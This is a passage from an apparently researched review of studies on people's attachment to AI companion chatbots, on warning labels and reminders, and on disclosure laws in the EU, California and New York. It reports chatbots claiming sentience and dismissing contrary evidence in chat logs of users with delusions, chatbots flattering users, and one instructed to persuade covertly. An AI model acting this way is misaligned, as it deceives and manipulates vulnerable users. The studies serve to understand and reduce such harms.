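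The trial's best-known result concerns how much people thought the chatbot had affected their relationships, whether for better or worse. Anthropomorphism had no significant link with the social health questionnaire, which asked about the relationships themselves. Its link with perceived effects was also just as strong among people who played word games (0.31). People who attribute a mind to a word game and say it has affected their relationships may just tend to give high ratings. The trial also did not randomly assign anthropomorphism, so people who enjoyed Replika for other reasons might have rated it as both more human and more helpful.

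Four weeks after the trial, 14 of the 65 people in the Replika group who answered a follow-up had kept using it, while 40 of the 65 who had played word games had kept playing. The researchers had assigned people to Replika, and whatever bond most of them formed with it was not strong enough to keep them using it.

### Pleasant conversations and more loneliness

Fréget and colleagues asked half of their French participants to have at least one personal conversation a day for a month with an AI tool of their choice. This group became lonelier, more depressed, less satisfied with life and more likely to eat dinner alone than the group who carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the AI group also spent less time with friends and family in person, although they had found the conversations pleasant.

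The trial can't show whether Osmonbekov's further claim is true, that people thought the conversations went better than they would have with a human. In their plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, the researchers proposed asking how pleasant people's personal conversations with AI had been. The answers can be used to compare the two groups' AI chats, but not to compare AI chats with human ones.

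The control group kept its usual habits, including any use of AI. According to the trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, this group was also to record the days on which they had personal conversations with an AI. The trial therefore compares having more of these conversations with having fewer, and it measures the effect of being asked to have them, whether or not people did. Because the request was randomly assigned, the rise in loneliness is much better evidence of harm than a survey showing that heavy users are lonely.

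The cause of the harm is less clear. Spending time each day on feelings and worries might lower anyone's spirits, with or without an AI. The trial can't rule this out because its control group carried on as usual, but a third group that wrote about the same topics in a diary could have tested for it. The researchers' plan listed rumination and the replacement of human company as possible mechanisms. The extra dinners eaten alone fit the second. Fréget told Osmonbekov that an AI might also reinforce people's grievances and leave them less inclined to go out or call somebody.

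The trial was large enough to detect very small effects, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its importance. The researchers calculated that, with a planned final sample of 8,000, they would probably detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. If the true effect on loneliness were that small, a random person from the AI group would be lonelier than a random person from the control group about 52 times in 100.

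The psychologist Nicholas Epley, quoted by Osmonbekov, thinks that chatbots fail to give people the sense of being known by another person. If he is right, a pleasant month left people lonelier mainly because they knew their partner wasn't human. The trial can't test this idea because everyone in it knew they were talking to an AI.

The ChatGPT trial that Shi and colleagues analysed gives some support to the French result. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), who first reported on the trial, found that discussing personal topics slightly increased loneliness. This comparison is better controlled than the French trial's because everyone in it used ChatGPT daily. However, loneliness fell slightly across the whole trial, and because every group used ChatGPT, we can't tell whether it caused the fall. People who chatted for longer were lonelier, but they chose how long to chat, so the longer chats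 may not have been the cause.

A 12-month survey suggests that loneliness and using chatbots for company may each increase the other. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, published in *Psychological Science*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. Increased use of chatbots for company predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, chatbot use had no significant effect, but people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. If loneliness leads people to chatbots, surveying lonely users only once can't show that chatbots made them lonely.

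Few people in the randomised trials had sought out a chatbot for company. In the ChatGPT trial, 71% had never used a companion chatbot. People who seek one out often say they did so because they were lonely, and Shi and colleagues' results suggest that people who want an AI get the most from talking to one.

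## What users of companion chatbots say and write

Outside the trials, many people have tried a chatbot for company, though most don't become attached. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) reports a survey in which nearly 80% of 18- to 34-year-olds in the United States and Britain had some experience using chatbots for companionship. Under 10% of 25- to 34-year-olds felt an emotional bond with an AI, the highest share of any group.

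Users who become attached to a companion chatbot usually know that it is software, and many wrote the instructions that give it its character. But "it's only an AI" also implies that the chatbot doesn't feel or care. Users can learn from a label that the chatbot is software, but people who accept this still disagree about whether it feels or cares.

### "Just a server"

For *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), Pang, Wang and colleagues interviewed 30 people, recruited mainly through the Chinese social platform rednote, who were in romantic or other intimate relationships with an AI. Most were young women. One said she knew her partner was "just a server sitting somewhere", but that the butterflies she felt when he messaged were "entirely real". Another sensed that what her partner told her "might be deceptive", but she was "still very moved". She valued feeling that she had someone behind her,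 which made her less lonely.

Pang and colleagues compare this to a "magic circle", a term from game studies for a space in which players agree to treat the game as real. Their participants worked to stay inside it. One opened the app only late at night with the lights off. Another's companion had forgotten their history. She knew why, but decided that in their role-play a car crash had given him amnesia, so that she "wouldn't have to admit the memory context window had reset". (The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once.)

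Participants disagreed about whether their companion was someone or only software. One man said that his was still just code. A woman who was sure that hers had no genuine feelings compared him to a host hired at a bar. Another stopped controlling her companion so strictly because she "did not want him to suffer anymore". A fourth blamed her companion's lapses on memory limits and the text he was trained on, but still asked, "why can't he exist?" If asked what their partner was, all four would have correctly answered "AI", which is all that label experiments check.

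The researchers also asked participants whether they saw the relationship as virtual or real. Twelve called it virtual, four real, six both, and eight said it had begun as virtual and become real. Judging by the durations in the paper, the typical relationship had lasted 4 months among the twelve who called it virtual and 11 months among the other eighteen. A companion may come to feel more real with time, or people for whom it never feels real may leave within months. The study would have missed people who left, because it included only those still in a relationship. Participants also had to have written at least ten posts or comments about their AI partner to take part, which skews the sample towards the most committed users.

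### One-sided relationships

Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, surveyed 303 American users of the companion apps Replika and Character.ai. They conclude that users form one-sided relationships with the companion, like those of viewers with a television host, and treat it as an individual separate from themselves. Users who thought their companion more capable of thinking, planning and acting had stronger one-sided bonds, engaged with it more and were more attached to it. When the researchers analysed the different ways users saw their companion together, only this perception consistently predicted one-sided bonds, while seeing the companion as able to feel, the other half of the mind perception scale, did not.

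A single survey can't establish that the steps happen in this order. About half of the statistical paths still held when the researchers swapped the two middle steps.

In a follow-up, 110 of these users chatted once a week for four weeks with "Study Bot", a plain chatbot running on GPT-4.1. The table shows how much lower they rated Study Bot than their own companion on seven-point scales. An asterisk marks a statistically significant gap.

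| Rating | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79* | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Capacity to think and act | 0.15 | 0.55* | 0.33* | 0.27 |
| Capacity to feel | 0.77* | 0.88* | 0.80* | 0.90* |
| Strength of the relationship | 0.92* | 1.17* | 0.95* | 0.81* |

Hwang and colleagues emphasise that most ratings of Study Bot moved towards those of people's own companions from the third week. But the gap in attachment between the two was about the same in week 4 as in week 1, so the ratings look more like a dip and a recovery than a growing bond. People seem to have brought their feelings about their own companion to the first chat. Only 84 participants remained by week 4, and people less engaged with Study Bot were more likely to have left, which would narrow the gaps.

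After four weeks, people reported almost as much attachment to Study Bot as to their own companion, though they rated it nearly a full point less capable of feeling. So attachment does not seem to depend closely on believing that the partner has feelings. People still rated their relationship with Study Bot as weaker, based on statements such as "My AI companion is irreplaceable to me". They can evidently become attached to a new chatbot without thinking of it as a replacement for the old one.

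### When a company changes the companion

A software update makes it hard to ignore that a companion is a company's product. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which users reportedly found colder than the previous model. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in which Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, covering the 30 days before and after each change.

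The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Posts expressing sadness and anger about a loss also became more common, and users described their chatbot as "gone" or "someone else". About 20% of these posts about loss on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

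Because posts changed so soon after the updates, the updates probably caused the change. But customers complain when any product gets worse, and an update can draw angry people to a forum, so the rise in negative posts overstates the grief. The posts about losing someone are better evidence of a bond. An earlier study, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), found that active Replika users felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend and expected to mourn its loss more than the loss of any other technology.

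*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) reports that some users feel grief comparable to losing a person. *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, a summary on OpenAI's community forum, explains how people can mourn something they know is software. Many users think of the companion as separate from the company and the model that run it, so they can believe that it still exists but that the company has trapped, censored or replaced it. Knowing that a company controls the software helps them explain the loss but doesn't make it less painful.

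Users also use their technical knowledge to preserve the bond. According to *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), they write instructions to restore a companion's old behaviour or move it to another platform. In July 2026, at least two major Chinese platforms removed the humanlike characters that users had created, on the day new rules on such services took effect. For *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover disappeared this summer"), the journalist 姜 (2026) interviewed more than ten people who had lost partners this way. All of them knew that their partners were software, but they disagreed about whether copying the data would save them. Some exported chat logs of over a million characters to programs on their own computers. Others believed that the companion would not be the same after the move, among them Cheng Yu, who runs a hotpot restaurant and had told nobody about the relationship.

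Some of the Chinese users insisted that they were not emotionally dependent and were only defending their digital property. The new rules targeted emotional dependence, so users had a reason to play down their feelings. Elsewhere, people who want a company to restore a companion may have a reason to exaggerate theirs.

### Nineteen chat logs

Chat logs avoid some of these problems, because people wrote the messages before any researcher asked about them. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. Some believed they had discovered new physics, and one died by suicide. The researchers defined 28 kinds of message, such as a user expressing romantic interest, had a language model label every message, and checked a sample by hand.

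All 19 users expressed romantic or friendly affection for the chatbot and wrote messages that treated it as sentient. In 18 of the logs, the chatbot also claimed to have emotions or be sentient. The paper puts the number of users who expressed romantic interest at 19 in one place and 15 in another. The lower figure matches the number of users with at least five such messages.

These users could believe the chatbot had a mind without mistaking it for a human. One, who knew it was a commercial product but believed somebody was trapped inside, told it, "I'm going to stop paying the corporation that keeps you enslaved in here". Nine of the logs included discussions of AI sentience. A notice reading "This is an AI" would not contradict the belief that an AI has become conscious. A statement that the chatbot has no feelings would, but the chatbot's own messages could then contradict that statement.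 When one user brought up articles and other people's accounts as evidence against its sentience, the chatbot dismissed them.

In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. The user's affection and the chatbot's claims may have encouraged each other. The published analysis does not establish whether chatbots claimed to be sentient before users believed they were, so it does not show that the chatbots persuaded them.

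The finding that all 19 users misread the chatbot's sentience also partly reflects how the researchers chose the logs. They left out logs without signs of delusion, and treating the chatbot as sentient was one of those signs. Misreadings were also hard to judge from the text. All three human raters agreed on whether the chatbot had claimed sentience in 17 of 20 messages, but they agreed on whether the user had misread it in only 11 of 20. A user who writes about "two sentient beings" may mean it literally or may be playing along, like the woman whose companion had amnesia. One user in the logs started with fiction and seems to have ended up convinced that the chatbot was a sentient version of a character.

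Moore and colleagues end with a user who had accused the chatbot of lying. The user wrote "you're just an AI", then suggested that "you didn't know you were lying" and promised not to abandon it, because a true friend wouldn't. This user saw the chatbot as an AI but still thought it could be mistaken, be forgiven and be a friend.

### Bonds, attachment and addiction

Psychologists use "attachment" more strictly than most of these users do. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a critical review led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo. In classic attachment theory, a person wants to stay close to an attachment figure, turns to it when distressed, uses it as a secure base for exploring the world and feels distress when separated from it. Addiction involves losing control over a habit, letting it crowd out other parts of life,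 or continuing it despite real harm.

A review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots found that people formed personally meaningful bonds with them, but the studies did not demonstrate attachment in the strict sense or a distinct addiction. In one of the studies, a survey of students who used Replika, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. Feeling supported is compatible with attachment, but it does not show that the chatbot serves all four functions of an attachment figure.

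The review covers work up to 2025 and is not exhaustive. The reviewers had lost their original search records and reconstructed the set of studies. Some of Pang and colleagues' participants described several of the functions, including comfort in distress, more confidence at work and dread of losing the companion. But these participants already regarded the AI as a partner, and the interviewers did not test whether they turned to it when distressed or did better because of it.

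Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, take the opposite view and divide users' reports into addiction to role-play, to companions and to endless questions. Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, cites a study that defines addiction as excessive attachment to an AI and difficulty stopping, so a strong bond already meets one of the two criteria. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some questionnaires may confuse emotional dependence with practical dependence. A student who panics without ChatGPT the night before a deadline could score highly without feeling any affection for it.

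### What these users can show about cause

One honest account is enough to show that a person can know a partner is software and still love it. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, collected thousands of Reddit posts that a language model judged relevant to teenagers. They conclude that knowing the AI was artificial "did not prevent guilt, obligation, grief, or distress". But their search gave extra weight to posts that combined attachment with distress, so it was unlikely to find people who had avoided getting attached because they knew the partner was an AI. Like the trials, the posts have no comparison group of people who believed their partner was human.

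Accounts from self-selected users also can't show whether a companion made their lives better or worse. To explain why some participants described healing and others dependence, Pang and colleagues argue that an AI amplifies whatever emotional state a person brings to it. But people often recover from a break-up without an AI, and it is hard to use interviews to test a theory that allows for both improvement and decline.

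*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) matched Replika users on Reddit with similar people and compared how each group's posts changed over time, which removes the effect of stable differences between the groups. Replika users came to write more about relationships and express more grief, but they also used more language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts.

Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* also describes interviews with 18 people who used AI companions. They often reported turning to a companion when they were lonely, grieving or going through a breakup. Any of these could lead someone to install Replika and also make their posts sadder over the following months. Matching people on their earlier posts would not remove that effect if the trouble began after those posts or if they had never written about it.

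## Tests of reminders and warning labels

The woman who called her AI partner "just a server sitting somewhere" would learn nothing from a notice reading "This is an AI". The label experiments changed whether people believed they were talking to a human or an AI, whereas a reminder usually goes to someone who already knows. It may still bring the fact to mind when the user wasn't thinking about it, or add something less obvious, such as that the chatbot has no feelings. Either might change how close the user feels, but we can't estimate by how much from the difference between human and AI labels. We also can't estimate it from the reactions of people who learned the truth late, because they had to cope with having been deceived as well.

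New York and California nevertheless require reminders in companion chatbots, and a few experiments from 2026 tested similar notices.

### Three banners on a flattering chatbot

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with users even when they are wrong. In it, 2,610 people each had an eight-turn conversation with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o about a real dispute from their own lives, such as one about excluding somebody. The researchers had instructed the model to treat whatever the person had done as reasonable.

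One group saw no label, and the other three saw a banner that stayed above the chat throughout. The first banner was a plain notice that read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The second warned that the AI might agree with users and validate them even when they were wrong. The third added that such behavior had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being. The table gives the differences from the unlabelled group as effect sizes, with asterisks marking those that are statistically significant.

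| Rating | Plain AI notice | Sycophancy warning | Warning plus harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | Under 0.08 either way | −0.18* | −0.16* |
| Trust in its competence | Under 0.08 either way | −0.11* | −0.11* |
| Objectivity | Under 0.08 either way | −0.11* | −0.11* |
| Likelihood of using it again | Under 0.08 either way | −0.15* | −0.11* |
| Perceived responsiveness | Under 0.08 either way | 0.07 or less either way | 0.07 or less either way |
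| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The plain notice had no detectable effect on any outcome. The result for perceived responsiveness is the most useful one here for the question of bonding, because Ibrahim and colleagues asked about the same six feelings as Yin, Jia and Wakslak. Yin and colleagues' AI label lowered that score by 0.49 compared with a human label. Ibrahim and colleagues' plain notice changed it by less than 0.08, and given the margin of error, an effect much above 0.2 is unlikely. The two experiments differ in other ways too, but a smaller effect is what we would expect if people in the unlabelled group already knew they were talking to an AI.

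The paper doesn't report asking them. However, everyone had to rate "the AI chatbot's responses" in the questionnaire, so anyone who had missed that the chatbot was an AI would have learned it by then.

The stronger warnings changed opinions of the chatbot slightly. The sycophancy warning reduced trust in the chatbot's morals by d = 0.18, meaning that a random person who saw it would trust the chatbot's morals less than a random person who saw no label about 55 times in 100. People who saw this warning felt just as understood and cared for as everyone else. They may have concluded that the chatbot was less honest but enjoyed its sympathy just as much.

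The warnings also did not clearly protect people from the flattery, though the paper's title is a little firmer on this point than the data. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance to conclude that a label gave no meaningful protection only if the confidence interval excluded an improvement of 0.15 or more. For willingness to repair the relationship, the plain notice and the longest warning met this standard. For people's belief that they were in the right, the intervals reach improvements of 0.15, 0.19 and 0.20, so the two stronger warnings may have helped a little. The study also had no group with a more candid chatbot, so its evidence that the flattery influences people at all comes from an earlier experiment.

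### Telling people something new

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults chat for two to six turns with a version of GPT-5.6 that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. A third of the participants saw no label. Another third had to spend at least ten seconds on a card explaining that their partner was an AI, and then chatted between two banners that repeated this. When asked afterwards, 98–99% of people in every group said they had talked to an AI chatbot. Nearly 30% of the unlabelled group wrongly remembered seeing an AI label.

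The card and banners did not make people like the chatbot less. An equivalence test ruled out a difference of more than 5.2 points on a 100-point scale of warmth. Of the people shown the notice, 97.8% recalled it correctly, so few overlooked it. The notice also didn't weaken the chatbot's arguments, which moved opinions by 13.1 points on a 100-point scale with the notice and 12.6 without it.

The remaining participants saw the same card with the chatbot's instructions added, which were to change their opinion on a particular policy and not to admit doing so. Their opinions moved by only 6.3 points, and they rated the chatbot 5 points colder than people who saw the plain notice did. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that a notice works when people learn something new from it.

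That explanation doesn't quite fit the sycophancy warnings, which presumably told some people something new but still had little effect on how they saw their own behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a general warning may not feel personal, because people readily accept that others are susceptible to flattery but doubt that they are themselves. But general warnings can work against political persuasion by AI. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 people in which warnings reduced the persuasive effect of AI by about 48%. A general warning and a more specific one had similar effects, although neither estimate was precise.

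The subject of the conversation may matter more than how specific the warning is. People can easily discount a chatbot's arguments on tax policy once they hear it has an agenda, but they have a reason to go on believing it when it tells them something they want to hear, such as that a quarrel wasn't their fault. If so, warnings should work worst where people want what the chatbot offers, such as the sympathy and company of a companion chatbot. None of these experiments measured closeness or lasted longer than one conversation.

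### Reminders in the chatbot's own words

In an interview for *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real* (Kokal, 2026), the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius points out that people can know a chatbot isn't human and still feel that it is "a bit sentient". The New York law addresses this by requiring companion chatbots to state that they can't feel human emotion. Neither Ibrahim and colleagues nor Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested such a statement.

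The closest test is in *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025), where 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15, each with a parent, read two conversations between a student and a chatbot. In both, classmates had ignored the student's ideas for a group project. One chatbot replied warmly, with lines like "I've got your back no matter what happens". The other mentioned that AI doesn't experience feelings and gave similar advice in a neutral tone.

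On a five-point scale, the adolescents rated the neutral chatbot as less emotionally close (2.83 against 3.62) and less human-like (3.30 against 4.03). But only one sentence in the neutral conversation was about feelings. The rest differed from the other conversation in tone, and Telari and colleagues found that a factual manner lowers closeness even without a reminder. To isolate the reminder's effect, the researchers would have needed a warm chatbot that also said it had no feelings.

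On average, the adolescents in Kim and colleagues' study rated the neutral chatbot 0.41 points less helpful than the other chatbot, a bigger drop than the 0.31 points it lost on trust. These averages don't support the paper's claim that the adolescents found the two chatbots similarly helpful, which would mean that a more candid style doesn't make a chatbot less useful. After adjusting for the adolescents' characteristics, Kim and colleagues found no significant difference in helpfulness (p = 0.082), but with 284 people rating both chatbots, a raw gap of 0.41 is too large to put down to chance.

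About two-thirds of the adolescents who expressed a preference chose the warm chatbot, and 14% chose the neutral one. Those who chose the warm one had worse family relationships and more anxiety than those who chose the neutral one. The adolescents such a reminder is meant to protect may therefore be the most likely to leave for an app without it. The study can't show whether they would, because participants only read someone else's conversation.

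### Could reminders do harm?

Laestadius, of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher at Michigan State University, argued in a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that reminders should not be assumed to be safe. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they think that reminders may fail to reduce attachment, distress isolated people or even strengthen the bond. They present these as risks to investigate, and the evidence for them varies a good deal.

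The claim that reminders may fail has the most support. Laestadius told Kokal that she and Campos-Castillo had found Replika users forming long friendships and romances with the chatbot while fully aware that it was an AI, as its makers clearly advertise. Interviews and forum posts in other studies also show that knowledge doesn't prevent attachment. Reminders could still reduce it, just as smokers who know that smoking is dangerous may still smoke less with a warning on every packet. The two experiments with banners tested reminders more directly and found no effect of a plain notice on warmth or perceived responsiveness, but their participants had no existing relationship with the chatbot.

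Reminders could strengthen a bond if people confide in chatbots because a machine won't judge them or gossip, and if confiding makes them feel closer. A reminder that the partner is a machine would then encourage both. Some users do give this reason for confiding. In one post collected by Namvarpour and colleagues, a user said they felt free to talk because nobody real was there to judge them. But in experiments, people have on average revealed about as much to partners they believed were human as to partners they believed were machines. The claim that confiding makes people feel closer rests on decades of research on self-disclosure between people.

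The third step is conjecture. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's universities describe no study that gave people a reminder and found that they confided more. Participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study discussed quarrels in which they might have been at fault, so reassurance that no human was listening could have helped, but the plain notice didn't make them feel better understood or more eager to return. The researchers didn't publish a comparison of how much people revealed, so this is only weak evidence against the idea that reminders make people confide more.

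If a reminder does nothing because users already know they are talking to an AI, it shouldn't hurt them or make them confide more. All three claims can be true, however, if a reminder leaves beliefs unchanged but makes a painful fact harder to ignore. Pang and colleagues describe a participant who opened her companion app only late at night with the lights off, apparently to keep such facts out of mind.

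To support their claim about distress, Laestadius and Campos-Castillo cite what researchers have called the "bittersweet paradox" of emotional connection with AI, in which people take comfort from a chatbot but are sad that it isn't human. A participant in another study, *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), wrote, "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI", because there seemed to be nobody else to vent to. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises a post by someone who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a companion over more than a year. When an update made its replies colder and more distant, the person felt rejected and grieved, despite knowing it wasn't human.

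These accounts show that the thought can hurt. They don't show that a notice would make it hurt more, since the first person was already sad without one and the second person's companion had changed its whole manner. However, *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), a study of posts by Character.AI users, describes a third person who was upset to know that a chatbot was artificial because it had claimed to be "real". This person might have been less distressed if the chatbot had never made those claims.

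The most serious concern about reminders is suicide. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that a vulnerable person who reads that a companion isn't "in this reality" might try to leave reality to join it. Campos-Castillo told UW-Milwaukee that a young person who died by suicide had expressed a similar wish in a final message. Laestadius told Kokal that some Replika users had described feeling suicidal when their chatbot behaved erratically and broke the illusion. But erratic behaviour from a trusted companion is a much bigger shock than a standard notice, and none of these accounts identifies a reminder as the trigger. In *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo discusses two teenagers who had been interested in "shifting" to alternate realities and says it is unclear whether that interest, their chatbot use or other troubles came first. The danger is conjecture, but it is serious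 enough to affect how researchers test reminders and whom they include.

### Users who lose track

The strongest argument for reminders applies to a minority of users. Nearly everyone in a short paid study knows that their chat partner is an AI, but some of the users in Moore and colleagues' chat logs came to believe over months that their chatbot was conscious. The minority may also include children and people in a mental health crisis. In a health advisory, an expert panel of the American Psychological Association encourages developers to build in notifications that the chat partner is an AI.

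An experiment that reports only averages would probably miss a benefit to such people. Suppose 2% of users have lost track of what they are talking to, and a reminder lowers their feeling of being cared for by 0.49, as the AI label did in Yin and colleagues' study. If the reminder had no effect on anyone else, the average would fall by about 0.01. Researchers would need more than 150,000 people in each group to detect that reliably. Rare harms are just as hard to detect, so Ibrahim and colleagues' null result can't show whether reminders help or harm vulnerable users.

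*Technological folie à deux* (2025) explains how losing track of the fact that a chatbot is an AI might be dangerous. People who judge a chatbot by the habits they use with people can be misled, and a relationship with it makes it harder to assess its replies dispassionately. But the paper acknowledges that there is little direct evidence that seeing a chatbot as human-like makes people more open to its ideas. One study it cites found that seeing a chatbot as intelligent predicted changes in belief better than seeing it as conscious. If that holds for delusions, a reminder that the AI has no feelings would address the wrong belief, and a warning that it often agrees with people who are mistaken might be more useful.

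As an alternative to a banner, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests borrowing from role-playing games and regularly prompting users to adjust the chatbot's personality, so that they notice it is a character somebody has configured. This could backfire with committed users, many of whom already write their companion's character and are attached to it anyway.

### The missing experiment

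Nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly varies the timing or wording of reminders during chats with a companion. The banners in the 2026 experiments stayed on screen throughout the chat. A notice that interrupts a conversation after three hours is different, particularly if it arrives just after the user has written about a bereavement. It may also lose its effect with repetition, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that this could happen even to their more effective disclosure.

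Laestadius told Kokal that the data would have to come from people in emotional crisis. Researchers can't easily recreate such a crisis in a laboratory or get ethical approval to study people going through one. The chatbot companies have the conversations, and Laestadius wants them to share data and commit to releasing the findings, whatever they are.

A trial could start with adults who already use a companion and aren't in crisis. One group would get no reminders, another would read that the chatbot isn't human, and a third would read that it has no feelings. The reminders would appear either at the start of a session or partway through. Researchers could measure closeness with the IOS scale, ask about mood soon after each reminder, and measure how much people confided before and after it. To reliably detect an effect as small as 0.1, they would need about 1,600 people in each group, which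 is feasible for a company with millions of users. They would also have to stop the reminders for anyone who became distressed, so the trial would provide the least evidence about the users Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are most worried about.

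## Disclosure duties in law, in developers' rules and in ethics

Without waiting for such a trial, the European Union, China and several American states had put rules in force by December 2026 on what a chatbot must reveal about itself. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in US state legislatures in 2026. The rules are of three types. A start notice tells people at the beginning that their partner is an AI, a reminder repeats this during use, and a ban on denial prohibits a chatbot from claiming to be human. A statute often combines two of these, but each affects what a user knows in a different way, so different evidence bears on each.

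### Europe

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people learn they are dealing with an AI no later than the start of the first interaction (European Commission, *Article 50*). An amending regulation that entered into force six days before that date postponed other parts of the Act but not this requirement, according to the law firm COBALT. The only delay within Article 50 was for machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, and it ended on 2 December, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*. A company that breaks the disclosure rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

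A provider may leave out the notice if the partner's nature is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) read this exception narrowly. Otherwise it could cover many chatbots, since nearly everyone who opens ChatGPT knows what it is. The Guidelines limit the exception to cases with "almost no doubt left", and rule it out for systems open to the general public when the public includes people, such as children, for whom the AI is less obvious. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, as does a computer-controlled character in a single-player game, but a robotic pet that looks very like a real animal does not. The Commission's reason is that people who know chatbots exist may still not recognise one when they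 meet it. Zhu and Molnar's readers, for example, took unlabelled AI emails for human ones.

Under the guidelines, one prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough. The Commission expects periodic reminders to be necessary in riskier settings, such as AI companions, because users may become attached or dependent, but it sets no interval. A system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks or seems confused about whether they are talking to one. Calling the system an "assistant" is not enough, and neither is a line in the terms and conditions. The guidelines include all three types of rule, though the Act itself spells out only the notice at the start.

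The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. According to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the Commission approved the text in July, but it would apply only after formal adoption in all the EU's languages. The web page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) now has translations and describes the guidelines as adopted.

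The duty extends to bots on social networks, so it is aimed at undisclosed accounts like those on r/changemyview. But this part of Article 50 requires no notice when a human properly reviews an AI's text and sends it as the main correspondent. Koko's helpers, who could edit or reject each draft, would probably fall outside the duty, and so would Zhu and Molnar's imaginary Alex, who sent an AI's email unchanged. The duty depends on who is talking, but people also seem to care who did the writing, since readers thought much worse of Alex once they knew an AI had written the email.

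### California, New York and the states that followed

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that respond in a humanlike way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. In *Adam's Law* (2026), Eichen and Leong say this is likely to include some general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the operator has to show a notice if a reasonable person "would be misled" into thinking the chatbot was human. The statute doesn't explain how to apply this test. Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law* (2025) suggests that companies might show the notice anyway, since users may sue.

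The law requires more for users whom the operator knows to be minors. The chatbot must tell them that it is an AI and, at least every three hours of continuing use, remind them to take a break and that it is not human, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243*. The July 2025 version of the bill would have required both the notice at the start and the three-hourly reminder for every user, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243*.

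The New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025) requires an operator to notify every user at the beginning of any interaction with an AI companion, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The notice must state that the user "is not communicating with a human". This section does not require a chatbot to state that it can't feel human emotion, though people sometimes say the law does.

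Suppose a 30-year-old woman talks to a companion app for 40 minutes every evening, and the app's description says plainly that the companion is an AI. In California, the operator could argue that no reasonable person would be misled and that it therefore never has to notify her. In New York, she sees a notice at the start of each session, up to 365 a year, but no three-hourly reminders because her sessions are too short. By comparison, a New Yorker who chats from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. would see about five notices that day. In the EU, she gets a start notice because the app is open to the general public, and probably some reminders too, at intervals the operator chooses.

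| | Start notice | Reminder | Ban on denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Everyone, unless the AI is obvious | Probably, for AI companions (guidelines) | Disclosure whenever someone asks (guidelines) |
| California (SB 243) | Adults if a reasonable person would be misled; known minors always | Known minors, at least every three hours | None |
| New York | Every user, at most once a day | Every user, at least every three hours | Under-18s, in a law signed in October 2026 |

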